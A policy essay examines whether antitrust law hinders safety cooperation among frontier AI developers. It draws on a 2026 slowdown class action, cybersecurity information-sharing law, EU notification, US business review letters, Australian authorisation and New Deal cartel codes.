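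The developers had not tested each other's unreleased models, where a warning would be most useful because faults could still be fixed before release. According to ICLE's summary, a March 2026 analysis in Lawfare suggested that antitrust concerns may limit cooperation on such models. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their next products away from their main competitors.

Anthropic and OpenAI were competing hard at the time. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken terms that forbid customers from using it to develop competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The companies could therefore keep a safety project separate from a commercial dispute, at least when the project involved models already available to the public.

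By September 2026, the two companies were also holding safety talks with Google DeepMind, for which OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation and not a broader agreement to slow or halt development. The talks are weaker evidence than the cross-evaluation, which produced public results, because companies can talk for weeks without sharing anything their lawyers would worry about.

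### Buist v. Anthropic

The subscribers filed their lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in northern California three days after Lehane described the talks. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the four plaintiffs make a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

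The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Within about an hour, Elon Musk shared the proposal and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman then agreed that developers should "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the plan's first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses and do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

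The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement. Altman promised to match the step of admitting outside evaluators, which would not by itself delay a model. Musk's three-word statement did not commit SpaceXAI to anything specific. A court might still infer an agreement from the statements taken together, or from evidence the plaintiffs have yet to obtain.

The plaintiffs also need to show a loss. They argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements as well as today's model, so a slowdown gives them less for the same price than competition would have. Levine reports that the plaintiffs accept the effect has not yet reached the products. The plaintiffs say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

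The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the defendants broke the law. The court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

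*Buist* shows that the risk of a private suit is real, but it is little evidence of how likely a developer is to lose one. The case concerns the pace of development, the riskiest subject for competitors to discuss, but the plaintiffs also cite the three companies' safety talks and an alleged working group that had met since July. A lawyer could reasonably worry that a plaintiff will present a harmless meeting about jailbreaks as part of a conspiracy.

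The plaintiffs' use of Amodei's request for a waiver also makes asking for permission riskier. Lawyers who foresaw this may not have wanted a record of their worries, which could explain why no laboratory had asked Woodward for a meeting. Another possible explanation is that the companies were not very worried.

### Cybersecurity as a test

Companies had the same worry about sharing information on cyberattacks. A bank that detects a new attack can help other banks by describing it, but the banks are competitors. Financial firms set up a joint centre in 1999 to share such warnings. In 2000 the DOJ told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge a similar plan for energy companies.

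Fourteen years later, in April 2014, the DOJ and the FTC reported that some companies were still reluctant to share threat information because lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies issued their policy statement to reassure companies that antitrust law was not a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

Several security companies that compete directly formed the Cyber Threat Alliance that year. They required each member to contribute a minimum amount of threat data, so that no company could take its rivals' information and give nothing back. The agencies' statement, issued shortly before, may have helped. But the founders did not wait for a statutory exemption, and an exemption would not have solved the free-riding problem that their contribution rule addressed.

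Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Unlike the agencies' statement, the Act's antitrust exemption also protects companies against private plaintiffs. The Act does not allow companies to fix prices, divide markets, or exchange customer lists or plans for future competition. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the Act also protects legal privilege, keeps commercial information confidential when companies share it with the government, and overrides conflicting state law.

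Just Security suggests that the Act may not have greatly changed what antitrust law allowed, but that it made the law much clearer. It also considers the Act too narrow for the new AI risks. For example, the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. It therefore probably covers distillation by a laboratory that steals passwords to reach a model, but may not cover distillation through excessive queries from a paid account.

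If fear of legal consequences had been the main obstacle, sharing should have increased after 2015 and stayed high while the protection lasted. The best public figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security runs under the Act to pass technical warnings between government and companies. In September 2024 the Department's inspector general reported that warnings had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, and that participation had fallen by more than half. A major federal contributor had stopped using the system because of security concerns, and the agency in charge had no plan to recruit and keep participants.

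The Act protected companies in the same way throughout those years, so a change in legal protection cannot explain the fall. To keep sharing, companies and agencies evidently also need to trust the system and find its warnings useful. But these figures cover only a government channel. The antitrust exemption matters most when one company contacts another directly, and no comparable public count of those exchanges exists. Total sharing could have risen while use of the government system fell.

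### When the protection lapsed

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a federal government shutdown. Its protections returned about six weeks later, then lapsed again briefly at the start of 2026 until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February.

These gaps are weak evidence of how much companies depend on the exemption. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that the autumn lapse had only a limited effect on sharing, but it gave no measurements. Even if that judgement was right, the lapse was short and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act. The February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, as Wiley Rein explains, and the agencies' 2014 statement remained in force throughout. A longer lapse with no prospect of renewal would be a better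 test.

A lapse can also show only whether companies stop sharing once they have started. By 2025 they had spent a decade building up contracts, staff and contacts. The exemption might have had most of its effect at the start, by persuading cautious lawyers to approve those arrangements. Many AI developers are at that stage now.

Business groups argue that they still need the Act. In July 2026 several of them told House leaders that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Gold Eagle is a new Treasury clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and fix vulnerabilities. This evidence again comes from organisations that want the protections to continue.

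The Act is now due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech. A developer that built a sharing programme around a similar AI exemption could lose its protection because of an unrelated dispute in Congress.

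### Telling legal fear from secrecy, rivalry and distrust

An exemption would remove only the legal obstacle to cooperation. A company might still refuse to share a discovery because it is valuable, because sharing would help a rival catch up, or because it doubts that the rival would protect the information or return the favour. Just Security accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Nobody outside the companies can see how often each reason is decisive.

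Fear of legal risk probably slows and narrows cooperation on threat information without preventing it. The Forum's members signed their agreement and began sharing signs of distillation without a new exemption. The best evidence that the law holds them back is that they have not discussed how to counter distillation, even though they share an interest in doing so.

It is harder to tell why developers don't test one another's unreleased models. Such tests could reveal a company's plans to a rival, and both its lawyers and its managers might object for that reason. If Congress granted an exemption and developers still tested only one another's public models, secrecy would be the more likely cause. If they began to exchange unreleased models soon afterwards, the law had probably been holding them back.

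Developers could provide better evidence before then by giving Congress or the agencies a confidential list of safety projects that their lawyers rejected, with the reason for each decision and any commercial objection from managers. The list would be the companies' own account, but officials could check it against internal messages from the time. It would also show whether the lawyers had stopped exchanges of technical warnings or agreements on pace. The agencies could address the exchanges with guidance, but guidance on agreements about pace would leave the companies open to another suit like *Buist*.

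## How long government approval takes

Suppose a company's lawyers won't let its engineers warn a rival about a flaw in both firms' models until an official approves. The warning loses value while the application is pending. Nobody has measured how fast safety findings go out of date, so the table below is based on the assumption that a finding's value halves every four months. The share of the value left after *t* months is then 2^(–*t*/4).

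| Wait for approval | Share of the finding's value left |
|---|---|
| One week | 96% |
| Three months | 59% |
| Six months | 35% |
| One year | 13% |

The British AI Security Institute's latest estimate of closed models' lead in cyber capabilities has a low end of four months. After four months, anyone may be able to download a model with the ability the warning was about.

How much value is lost while waiting for approval depends heavily on the type of safety work. Information about a jailbreak that attackers are already using might lose half its value in a week, so almost none would be left after three months. A good method for testing models might take two years to lose half its value, so it would still have 84 per cent after six months.

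### Europe's forty years of notification

The largest trial of official approval began in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in 1962. The founding treaty prohibited agreements that restrict competition but allowed exemptions for beneficial ones. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), the countries negotiating the treaty disagreed about whether an agreement should be void until an authority approved it or valid from the start if it met the conditions for exemption. They settled on wording that left the choice to later legislators, who chose approval in Regulation 17.

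They had good reasons at the time. Officials in Brussels knew little about the markets they were to supervise, Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law at all, and companies could not tell how anyone would interpret the new rules. Notifications would inform the officials, and their decisions would inform the companies. The procedure for an exemption was as follows:

1. The companies notified their agreement to the Commission. They did not have to, but most kinds of agreement could not gain an exemption otherwise, and the exemption could reach back no further than the date of notification. Notifying also protected them from fines while they waited.
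2. The Commission decided whether the agreement met the conditions that now stand in Article 101(3). National courts and authorities could enforce the prohibition, but only the Commission could grant an exemption.
3. Before deciding, it published a notice so that others could comment, and consulted a committee of national officials. It then published the decision. By 1999 it had to publish both documents in 11 languages.

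By 1967, four years after notifications began, the European Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases. A study for the Commission (2024) counted 642 decisions of all kinds in about 40 years of Regulation 17, or roughly 16 a year. At that rate, the Commission would have needed more than 2,000 years to issue formal decisions on all the cases it had accumulated by 1967.

The Commission coped by avoiding formal decisions. Many of the early cases were similar distribution contracts, and it exempted whole categories of agreement, including these. From the early 1970s it also sent "comfort letters", in which a senior official told the companies that their agreement seemed either to fall outside the prohibition or to qualify for exemption. The letters were faster than formal decisions mainly because they generally needed no published notice, no committee and less translation. By the late 1990s the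 Commission was sending 150 to 200 a year, and it closed more than 90 per cent of notifications informally.

A comfort letter had the same weakness as an American business review letter. The European Court of Justice held in 1980 that comfort letters did not bind national courts, which could treat them only as one fact to consider. Companies could therefore get a quick answer or one that protected them from everybody, but rarely both. Delays also continued. A speaker in the House of Lords (1994) recalled that the backlog was still considerable in 1982 and that companies and their lawyers were complaining about it.

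One formal decision closely resembles what AI developers might request. In late 1997 Europe's washing machine makers, which held more than 90 per cent of the market, notified the Commission of an agreement to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The agreement openly restricted what they could sell, but the Commission exempted it in January 1999, partly because it estimated that the environmental benefit to society was several times the extra cost to buyers. The case shows that an authority can approve a restriction on output for the public good. Approval took about 15 months, and a safety finding in the invented example would have kept 7 per cent of its value after that long.

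### What notification caught

Companies that secretly fixed prices did not ask for permission. The Commission acknowledged in its White Paper that companies almost never notified it of the most serious restrictions. In more than 35 years, it had prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. In *Trawling for Minnows*, Neven, Seabright and Papandropoulos (1998) used research in industrial economics to examine the Commission's decisions and procedures. As the title suggests, they thought the Commission mostly caught minor cases.

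Notifications took up time that officials could have used to look for cartels. They made up 58 per cent of new cases between 1988 and 1998, while the Commission's own investigations made up 13 per cent. An advisory committee had warned in 1961 that this would happen. Some companies also notified agreements tactically. If a national authority was investigating an agreement, the companies could notify it to the Commission, and the national authority had to give up the case as soon as the Commission opened proceedings.

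The Commission considered repairing the system. One option was to approve any agreement it did not oppose within six months, but it expected this to attract more notifications than its staff could handle. Simpler procedures would also have attracted more notifications, because companies would have had more reason to apply if they could count on a proper decision. Sharing the work with national authorities would have moved the notifications without reducing their number. The Community was also about to admit many new members, and the Commission called prior approval by one body "completely unsustainable" in an enlarged Community in the explanation of its proposed law, reproduced by EU Monitor.

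Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification from May 2004. Since then, an agreement that meets the conditions has been valid from the day the companies make it, and national authorities and courts can judge whether it meets them. The Commission expected to prohibit substantially more agreements once it stopped processing notifications. According to the 2024 study, it issued 121 prohibitions, including those for abuses of market dominance, in the last 16 years of the old system and 127 in 16 years of the new one. National authorities, including Britain's, adopted another 931 in the later period. The reform seems to have spread enforcement across Europe more than it increased the number of Commission cases, although these counts don't reflect how large the cases were.

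There are only a few frontier AI laboratories, so they would not submit 37,450 cases, and a dedicated office could probably keep up with their applications. But the Commission was also slow between 1989 and 1992, when it received only 200 to 280 notifications a year, because each formal decision required so many steps. An AI authority with few applications could still take a year over each one if it had to consult as widely. It would also have no reason to expect developers to apply if they were using safety as a pretext for collusion.

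One argument for keeping some form of notification is that competition authorities have little experience of AI safety agreements and so may make mistakes, whereas by 2004 European officials had decades of decisions to guide them. In the economic model in *European competition policy modernization*, notification works better than checking agreements afterwards if the authority often makes mistakes, but worse if it seldom does. This is plausibly because companies drop good projects when they fear being punished by mistake. In the same model, it is also better to exempt a whole category in advance when its expected benefit is very high, which seems true of technical warnings about attacks.

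Although the Commission has largely stopped issuing comfort letters, in April 2020 it sent one to an association of generic drug makers that wanted to coordinate the supply of scarce hospital medicines. European AI developers might therefore be able to ask the Commission for guidance in an emergency, though they have no general right to an answer.

### Business review letters

Business review letters from the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division and equivalent advisory opinions from the Federal Trade Commission generally take several months once the agencies have all the information they need, according to their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*. Companies need additional time to prepare their request and answer any further questions from officials.

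The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a standards body, asked for a letter about its patent policy in September 2014 and received one from the Department in February 2015, about four months later. In the invented example, that wait would halve the value of a safety finding. In 2020, under new leadership, the Department revised its view in a supplement that was more critical of the policy.

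The agencies moved much faster in the pandemic. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about public health and safety within seven calendar days of receiving full information. Applicants emailed a list of the participants, products, main customers and other suppliers, explained how long the arrangement would last and where it would apply, and attached any contracts. They could supply missing details by email or, if the Division agreed, by telephone. The Department's answer was valid for one year, and the companies could ask again.

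Five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, applied on 30 March 2020 to work together to find, import and distribute masks, gowns and medicines. Delrahim (2020), who headed the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, replied on 4 April that the Department did not intend to challenge them. The Department does not usually review conduct that has already begun, but it made an exception for this work, some of which was under way.

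Delrahim had several reasons for confidence after only five days. Federal emergency and health agencies were directing most of the work, and the Division's own lawyers regularly attended the meetings. The distributors promised to make all reasonable efforts to give sensitive commercial information only to the government. They also promised to dissolve the collaboration when the shortage ended and not to use it to raise prices or reduce output. Delrahim relied mostly on the companies' account of the facts, but his staff had seen enough of the work to check that account.

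The last promise limits how far the letter can serve as a precedent for AI. The distributors were cooperating to increase supply, whereas developers who agree to slow down would reduce or delay it. The Department could quickly approve an exchange of jailbreaks on similar reasoning, but it would need different reasoning to approve a joint pause.

Commentators on AI disagree about whether this procedure is fast enough. Just Security calls it too slow for urgent security work. Madhavi Singh, writing about Anthropic's Project Glasswing, thinks it would suit such a consortium and cites the pandemic letters as proof that it can be fast. She proposes that officials examine how long members keep exclusive access, what they exchange, and whether the security reasons for excluding others are genuine.

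Both could be right, because they concern different projects. Glasswing has a known list of members and a stated purpose, so one letter could cover its work for some time. A researcher who finds a flaw and wants to call a rival the next day would find even a seven-day procedure too slow, unless an earlier letter already covers such calls. The seven-day target was also set for a special pandemic procedure. One specialist who recommended such letters in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey still asked the Department of Justice and the FTC for prompt replies.

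Just Security describes another case in which the ordinary procedure would probably be too slow. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Several companies might want to allow longer but fear falling behind competitors if they do it alone. If they agreed on 90 days, they would need permission to wait the extra 60, and getting it could easily take longer than that.

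### Authorisation in Australia

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can authorise competitors to do things that would otherwise be illegal, including fixing prices. For cartels, it must be satisfied that the likely public benefit outweighs the likely harm. It interprets public benefit broadly and has, for example, authorised infant formula makers to agree not to advertise formula to the public, because breastfeeding has health benefits. An Australian developer could therefore argue directly that a safety agreement protects the public, an argument that the US Supreme Court rejected when the engineers made it.

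An application goes through these stages:

1. The companies apply before they begin, and the ACCC publishes the application and invites comments.
2. The ACCC issues a draft decision. Anyone affected can ask for a conference to discuss it.
3. It makes its final decision within six months of receiving a valid application. It can take up to six months more if the applicant agrees.
4. If the ACCC misses the deadline, the law treats the application as granted. Anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a tribunal to review an actual decision.

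The ACCC must decide by a deadline, so companies know the longest they will have to wait. The European Commission had no such deadline under Regulation 17, and companies could wait years without getting an exemption. An ACCC authorisation protects companies from private claims as well as from action by the ACCC.

In the invented example, a safety finding would still lose 65 per cent of its value in six months. But the ACCC can grant interim authorisation while it considers the full application. It did so within days in March 2020, when it allowed banks to coordinate on deferring small businesses' loan repayments and supermarkets to coordinate on keeping shops supplied. The supermarkets were still not allowed to agree on retail prices. The ACCC could revoke the interim authorisations at any time, and it consulted the public properly before making a final decision.

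Interim authorisation combines the speed of the American letter with protection from private suits. Its main risk is that officials may permit something harmful before competitors and customers can object. The ACCC accepted that risk during the pandemic for arrangements whose purpose was easy to understand. It might be more cautious about an agreement on the pace of AI development, since an official would find it hard to judge in a few days what people would lose from the delay or how much danger it would prevent.

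### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The United States has a stronger form of approval in section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the government bring companies together to make a "voluntary agreement" that serves national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies. The government has long used section 708 to arrange for commercial shipping companies to carry military cargo in a crisis.

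Several officials must make findings before the companies are protected. The President, or an official acting for him, first has to find that conditions may directly threaten the national defence or preparations for it. The official sponsoring the agreement must then certify that it is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. Government officials chair the meetings, the Department of Justice and the FTC monitor them, and the companies keep records for inspection.

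In return, a company sued under federal or state antitrust law, including by a private plaintiff, can use the agreement as a defence. The company must show that it acted within the agreement's terms, and it loses the defence if its purpose was to violate antitrust law.

These safeguards take time even in an emergency. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting in May to develop an agreement on medical supplies, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. Companies then needed a more detailed "plan of action" before they could coordinate on particular goods. The first plan, which covered protective equipment, followed in December. By then the medical distributors had been working under their business review letter for eight months.

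Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is exempt and stays in force unless Congress repeals it. A government that wanted to protect AI developers from suits like *Buist* therefore might not need a new statute. Officials could plausibly find that AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals threaten the national defence, and sponsor an agreement to share warnings about them. They would find it harder to show that a general slowdown was necessary and that no less restrictive measure would work, particularly since the government could instead ask Congress for a law binding every developer.

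### Why some approvals took days

The four procedures differ in speed, in the protection they offer and in what happens when officials do nothing.

| Procedure | Time taken | Protection | If officials do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 17, until 2004 | About 15 months for the washing-machine agreement | Full for a formal exemption, weak for a comfort letter | No exemption, but no fines for what the companies notified |
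| US business review letter | Usually several months; five days for the medical distributors | A statement of the Department's intentions | No assurance |
| Australian authorisation | Up to six months, or 12 with an extension; days for interim permission in 2020 | Covers the ACCC and private claims | Approval once the deadline passes |
| Section 708 agreement | Five months to the 2020 agreement, nearly nine to the first plan | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | No protection |

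A declared emergency helped the fast cases because officials could put other work aside and justify relaxing their usual rules. But an emergency alone did not guarantee speed. In the same emergency, a business review letter took five days and the section 708 agreement took five months, mainly because of the number of findings and consultations the Act requires. AI developers have no comparable declaration. If an authority waited for an AI emergency before designing a fast procedure, the procedure might come too late to help.

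Narrow scope also helped speed up approval. The distributors limited their work to pandemic supplies and did not share sensitive information with one another, while the Australian supermarkets had to keep setting their own prices. Developers could similarly limit an application, for instance to technical details of jailbreaks, with no discussion of customers or release dates. A pacing agreement is harder to narrow because it is about release dates.

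Officials also were familiar with the work or could observe it. The Antitrust Division's lawyers were already attending meetings on the distributors' project, so they did not have to learn about it from documents. An AI authority could do the same by sending a competition lawyer and a technical specialist to the Frontier Model Forum's meetings before anyone applied. The companies might speak less freely with officials in the room, but they would have less reason to fear that a plaintiff would later misrepresent what they said.

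The fast permissions were temporary or easy to withdraw, so officials did not need to be certain before granting them. This works best when stopping a project undoes most of its harm. The European Commission wanted to keep prior approval for large joint production ventures because they would be hard to break up afterwards. By the same reasoning, officials should be slower to let one laboratory examine another's unreleased model, because withdrawing permission would not remove what the visiting engineers had learned. They could let developers begin a joint pause provisionally, because the developers could restart work when told to, although customers would still have lost months of progress.

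Officials can avoid much of the delay by approving a channel for sharing instead of each message. For example, a group of developers might make one finding a month for three years, with each finding losing half its value every four months, as assumed earlier. If each finding needs its own three-month approval, the developers keep 59 per cent of the total value. If they apply once, when they make the first finding, and wait six months for permission to share everything of that kind, they keep about 93 per cent, because only the first six findings are delayed and they can share the other 30 immediately.

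Developers could prepare a joint pause in the same way. They could ask officials to approve the test that would trigger the pause, the pause's maximum length and the conditions for ending it, long before any model failed the test. Even a 15-month review might then be tolerable, provided no model failed during the review and the test was still a good one when it ended.

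## Whether official approval restrains collusion or protects it

Once officials have approved a joint pause or a channel for warnings, someone has to notice if companies start using it to avoid competing. Supporters of approval expect the authority to keep watch, while critics expect it to protect whatever it has approved. Governments have authorised cooperation between competitors often enough to test both expectations. But comparing the number of abuses under approved and secret agreements would be misleading, because approved agreements leave a public record, while secret ones are known only if someone exposed them.

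### Codes written by trade associations

In June 1933, during the Great Depression, Congress let American industries write their own rules, hoping that an end to "cut-throat" competition would raise wages and employment. The procedure in the National Industrial Recovery Act, formally U.S. Congress' *An Act To encourage national industrial recovery, to foster fair competition* (1933), was as follows:

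1. A trade association filed a statement about its activities and sent the President a draft "code of fair competition" for its industry.
2. The President had to find that the association admitted members on fair terms and truly represented the industry, and that the code was not designed to promote monopoly or oppress small firms. Other businesses that the code affected had a right to a hearing.
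3. He could attach conditions to protect consumers, competitors or employees, including a duty to submit reports and keep accounts.
4. Once he approved the code, it bound every firm in the industry. Breaking it was a crime, with a fine of up to $500 for each day.
5. Antitrust law did not apply to anything a firm did in compliance with the code. This exemption would end 60 days after the Act expired, which was due to happen in two years, and the President could cancel or change a code sooner.

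These safeguards look stronger than those in a business review letter, but officials lacked the time to apply them fully. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) reports that industries submitted more than 700 applications within six weeks, so officials could not review every provision. It cites the political scientist Donald Brand's view that the early codes came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

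The government approved 765 codes, many of which combined reasonable standards with restraints on competition. The handkerchief makers' code defined which hems a firm could advertise as "hand rolled", a rule that helped customers. The ice code stopped firms from luring away each other's workers, and the steel code stopped them from building new blast furnaces. If AI developers agreed to limit the computing power they use in training, the agreement would resemble the steel rule much more than the handkerchief rule.

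More than 400 codes required firms to file their prices with the code authority and announce any changes in advance. This let rivals match a price cut before the firm that made it had won any customers, so the firm had little reason to cut its price.

### Who the government policed

The National Recovery Administration (NRA), which ran the programme, opened a compliance division in October 1933 with 54 offices and about 1,400 staff. The division pursued firms that broke their codes by underpaying workers or competing in forbidden ways. Industry executives usually ran the codes and could report a rival to the local compliance board. The government was therefore helping cartels punish cheats, which private cartels find difficult.

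Its main sanction was to take away the Blue Eagle, an emblem that compliant firms displayed and that millions of shoppers had been urged to look for. Taylor and Klein express a firm's decision to obey the code as an inequality. The firm obeys if

π* − γ ≥ πᵈ − θ₁B − θ₂F

Here π* is the firm's profit if everyone follows the code, γ is the cost of complying (mostly higher wages), and πᵈ is the firm's profit if it alone cheats. B is the business it would lose if it lost the Blue Eagle, and F is its loss from a fine or prison sentence. θ₁ and θ₂ are the firm's estimates of how likely each penalty is.

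In an invented example, a firm that obeys the code earns $100,000 and pays $10,000 to comply, which leaves $90,000. It could earn $120,000 by cheating, but losing the emblem would cost it $80,000 and a fine would cost $20,000. If the firm believes each penalty has a 40 per cent chance, it expects $80,000 from cheating, so it obeys. If it comes to believe the chance is only 10 per cent, it expects $110,000 from cheating, so it cheats.

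Taylor and Klein argue that many of the National Recovery Administration's industry codes stopped working in the spring of 1934, although they remained law until the Supreme Court struck the system down a year later. The agency's local offices could only explain the rules and threaten further action, and it had to refer cases to other agencies for fines. When the first firms to cheat went unpunished, others lowered their estimates of the risk and cheated too.

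The same calculation applies to an AI pause. The government could enforce the pause by punishing members that secretly trained larger models, but if the pause were really a way to avoid competition, enforcing it would make the cartel more effective.

### What the codes did to competition

Taylor (2002), in *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal*, found that the New Deal cartel codes reduced manufacturing output, contrary to some economists' suggestion that cartels can expand it, for instance by letting firms plan with more certainty. Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, followed 66 industries month by month to see which code provisions mattered. Output growth was significantly lower in the months when a code was in force, and industries with more complex codes restricted output more successfully.

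The most effective codes had production quotas, limits on new capacity or a duty to file data with a central board. The data-filing rules worked only until the wave of cheating in spring 1934. This evidence is uncomfortable for anyone designing a verified pause, which would need quotas or capacity limits and a central body to collect compliance data.

*Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) uses cement plant records from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935 to show how pricing changed under the codes. Cement is heavy and expensive to move, so a plant competes mainly with the plants nearest to it. Before the codes took effect, a plant charged less if its nearest neighbour had low costs, as one would expect if it feared being undercut. Afterwards, the neighbour's costs made no difference to its price.

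The results for macaroni were less clear. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, found no change in the gap between makers' prices and costs. But different makers' prices moved closer together, changed less often and responded less to costs, which suggests that collusion increased. The makers may have stopped competing on price without gaining much, perhaps because of the higher wages their code required.

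Approval also seems to have helped collusion most in industries that were already organised. Schuldt and Taylor (2018) report in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance* that industries without an existing trade association were generally unable to collude under the Act. Frontier AI developers are few and already have an association, so they would probably find it easier than most industries to misuse an exemption.

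The effects may also have continued after the exemption ended. Alexander (1994) used manufacturing censuses to estimate how concentrated an industry had to be before its firms could profitably collude. The threshold was 60 per cent in 1933, disappeared in 1935 and returned at only 38 per cent in 1937. One explanation is that firms had learned how to coordinate while it was legal. A temporary waiver for AI developers might likewise leave them with contacts and habits that outlast it.

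This evidence is a limited guide to safety cooperation because the government wanted the codes to restrain competition. The codes show what happens when officials share an industry's aim, so they are most relevant to pacing agreements, which officials would approve because they slow the companies down, and much less relevant to the exchange of jailbreaks.

### The poultry code in the Supreme Court

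The Schechter brothers ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn under a code that the President had approved in April 1934. A committee chosen by the industry helped administer the code, alongside a supervisor whom officials could appoint only with the committee's approval. The charges against the brothers included letting butchers choose individual chickens when the code required customers to take whatever came out of the coop.

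In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned their convictions in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court held that Congress had given away its power to make law. The President had to make findings about the association proposing the rules, but these put hardly any limit on what the rules could contain. Justice Benjamin Cardozo called it "delegation running riot". The Court also held that Congress had no power to regulate the brothers' local sales and wages.

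The government had defended the codes by citing a national emergency and the need for voluntary cooperation. The Court replied that an emergency does not create new constitutional powers, and that the codes were not voluntary because they bound firms that had never agreed to them. It contrasted the codes with radio licensing, where Congress had set standards and an expert commission applied them after hearing evidence. If Congress let AI developers write binding safety rules for official approval, it would be wise to specify what the rules may cover and what evidence the approving authority must consider.

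### Encouragement without approval

The oil industry had a code too, administered by the Secretary of the Interior, who told an industry committee in 1933 that its task was to "stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis". The facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940) show how far companies can drift from what officials have asked for:

- In July 1934 the Secretary wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum. He asked Arnott to set up local committees to end price wars and bring prices back to normal levels. Arnott set up more than 50, and federal officials worked closely with them.
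- Early in 1935 one of Arnott's committees turned to the wholesale market. Small refiners were selling surplus gasoline cheaply, so each large company took on one or more of them as a "dancing partner" and bought up its surplus. There was no written contract.
- Purchases began in March, and the committee that arranged them also recommended prices, raising them each time. Nobody had obtained formal approval for the scheme, although officials had approved four earlier buying programmes under the code.
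- The Act expired in June 1935, but the companies kept buying into 1936.

The companies argued that their scheme served the government's own policy. The Court held that this was irrelevant because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and the companies had not followed that procedure. Even formal approval would have ended when the Act did.

A developer whose only protection was a minister's letter urging it to slow down would be in much the same position as Arnott. The ruling requires companies to get explicit permission, which at least produces a document that others can check. But federal officials had themselves asked competitors to meet about prices, and they did not stop the scheme that followed.

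### Cartels on a public register

Finland allowed cartels until the early 1990s and kept a register of them. The American Economic Association reports that more than 900 registered between 1959 and 1993. Registration was voluntary, so the register doesn't show how many others existed. *Cartels Uncovered*, by Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, accounts for this with a statistical model. In the model, each manufacturing industry either has a cartel or does not, but researchers can tell which only in some years. The model uses those years to estimate how often cartels form and break up. The results suggest that Finnish cartels tended to last once they had formed, and that almost every manufacturing industry had one by 1990.

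How long cartels last strongly affects how many industries have one. If an industry without a cartel forms one with probability *p* each year, and an existing cartel breaks up with probability *q* each year, the share of industries with cartels eventually settles at *p*/(*p* + *q*). With invented figures of 10 per cent for *p* and 2 per cent for *q*, that share is 83 per cent. If enforcement raised *q* to 20 per cent, the share would fall to 33 per cent, even with *p* unchanged.

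Austria let companies make cartel agreements legally binding until it joined the European Union in 1995. In *Registered Cartels in Austria*, Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues (2015) found that cartels with production quotas had their members report regularly. Legally binding agreements solve the problem of trust that AI developers describe, but they do so for companies overcharging the public as well as for those protecting it.

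In both countries the state knew about many cartels and did little to limit them. This is relevant to the Banks and Schiff bill, under which developers would notify the DOJ of joint delays. Unlike the Finnish cartels, the developers would have to prove good faith and a safety purpose if someone sued. Notification would help restrain developers only if officials read the notices and customers could still sue.

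The United States has allowed registered export cartels since 1918, when Congress passed the Webb-Pomerene Act. Companies may form an association to sell abroad and fix export prices if they register with the Federal Trade Commission and do not restrain trade at home. In *When Are Cartels Stable Contracts?* (1996), Andrew Dick used these associations to study what keeps a cartel together. Many broke up within a few years, so legal permission did not guarantee that members would keep cooperating.

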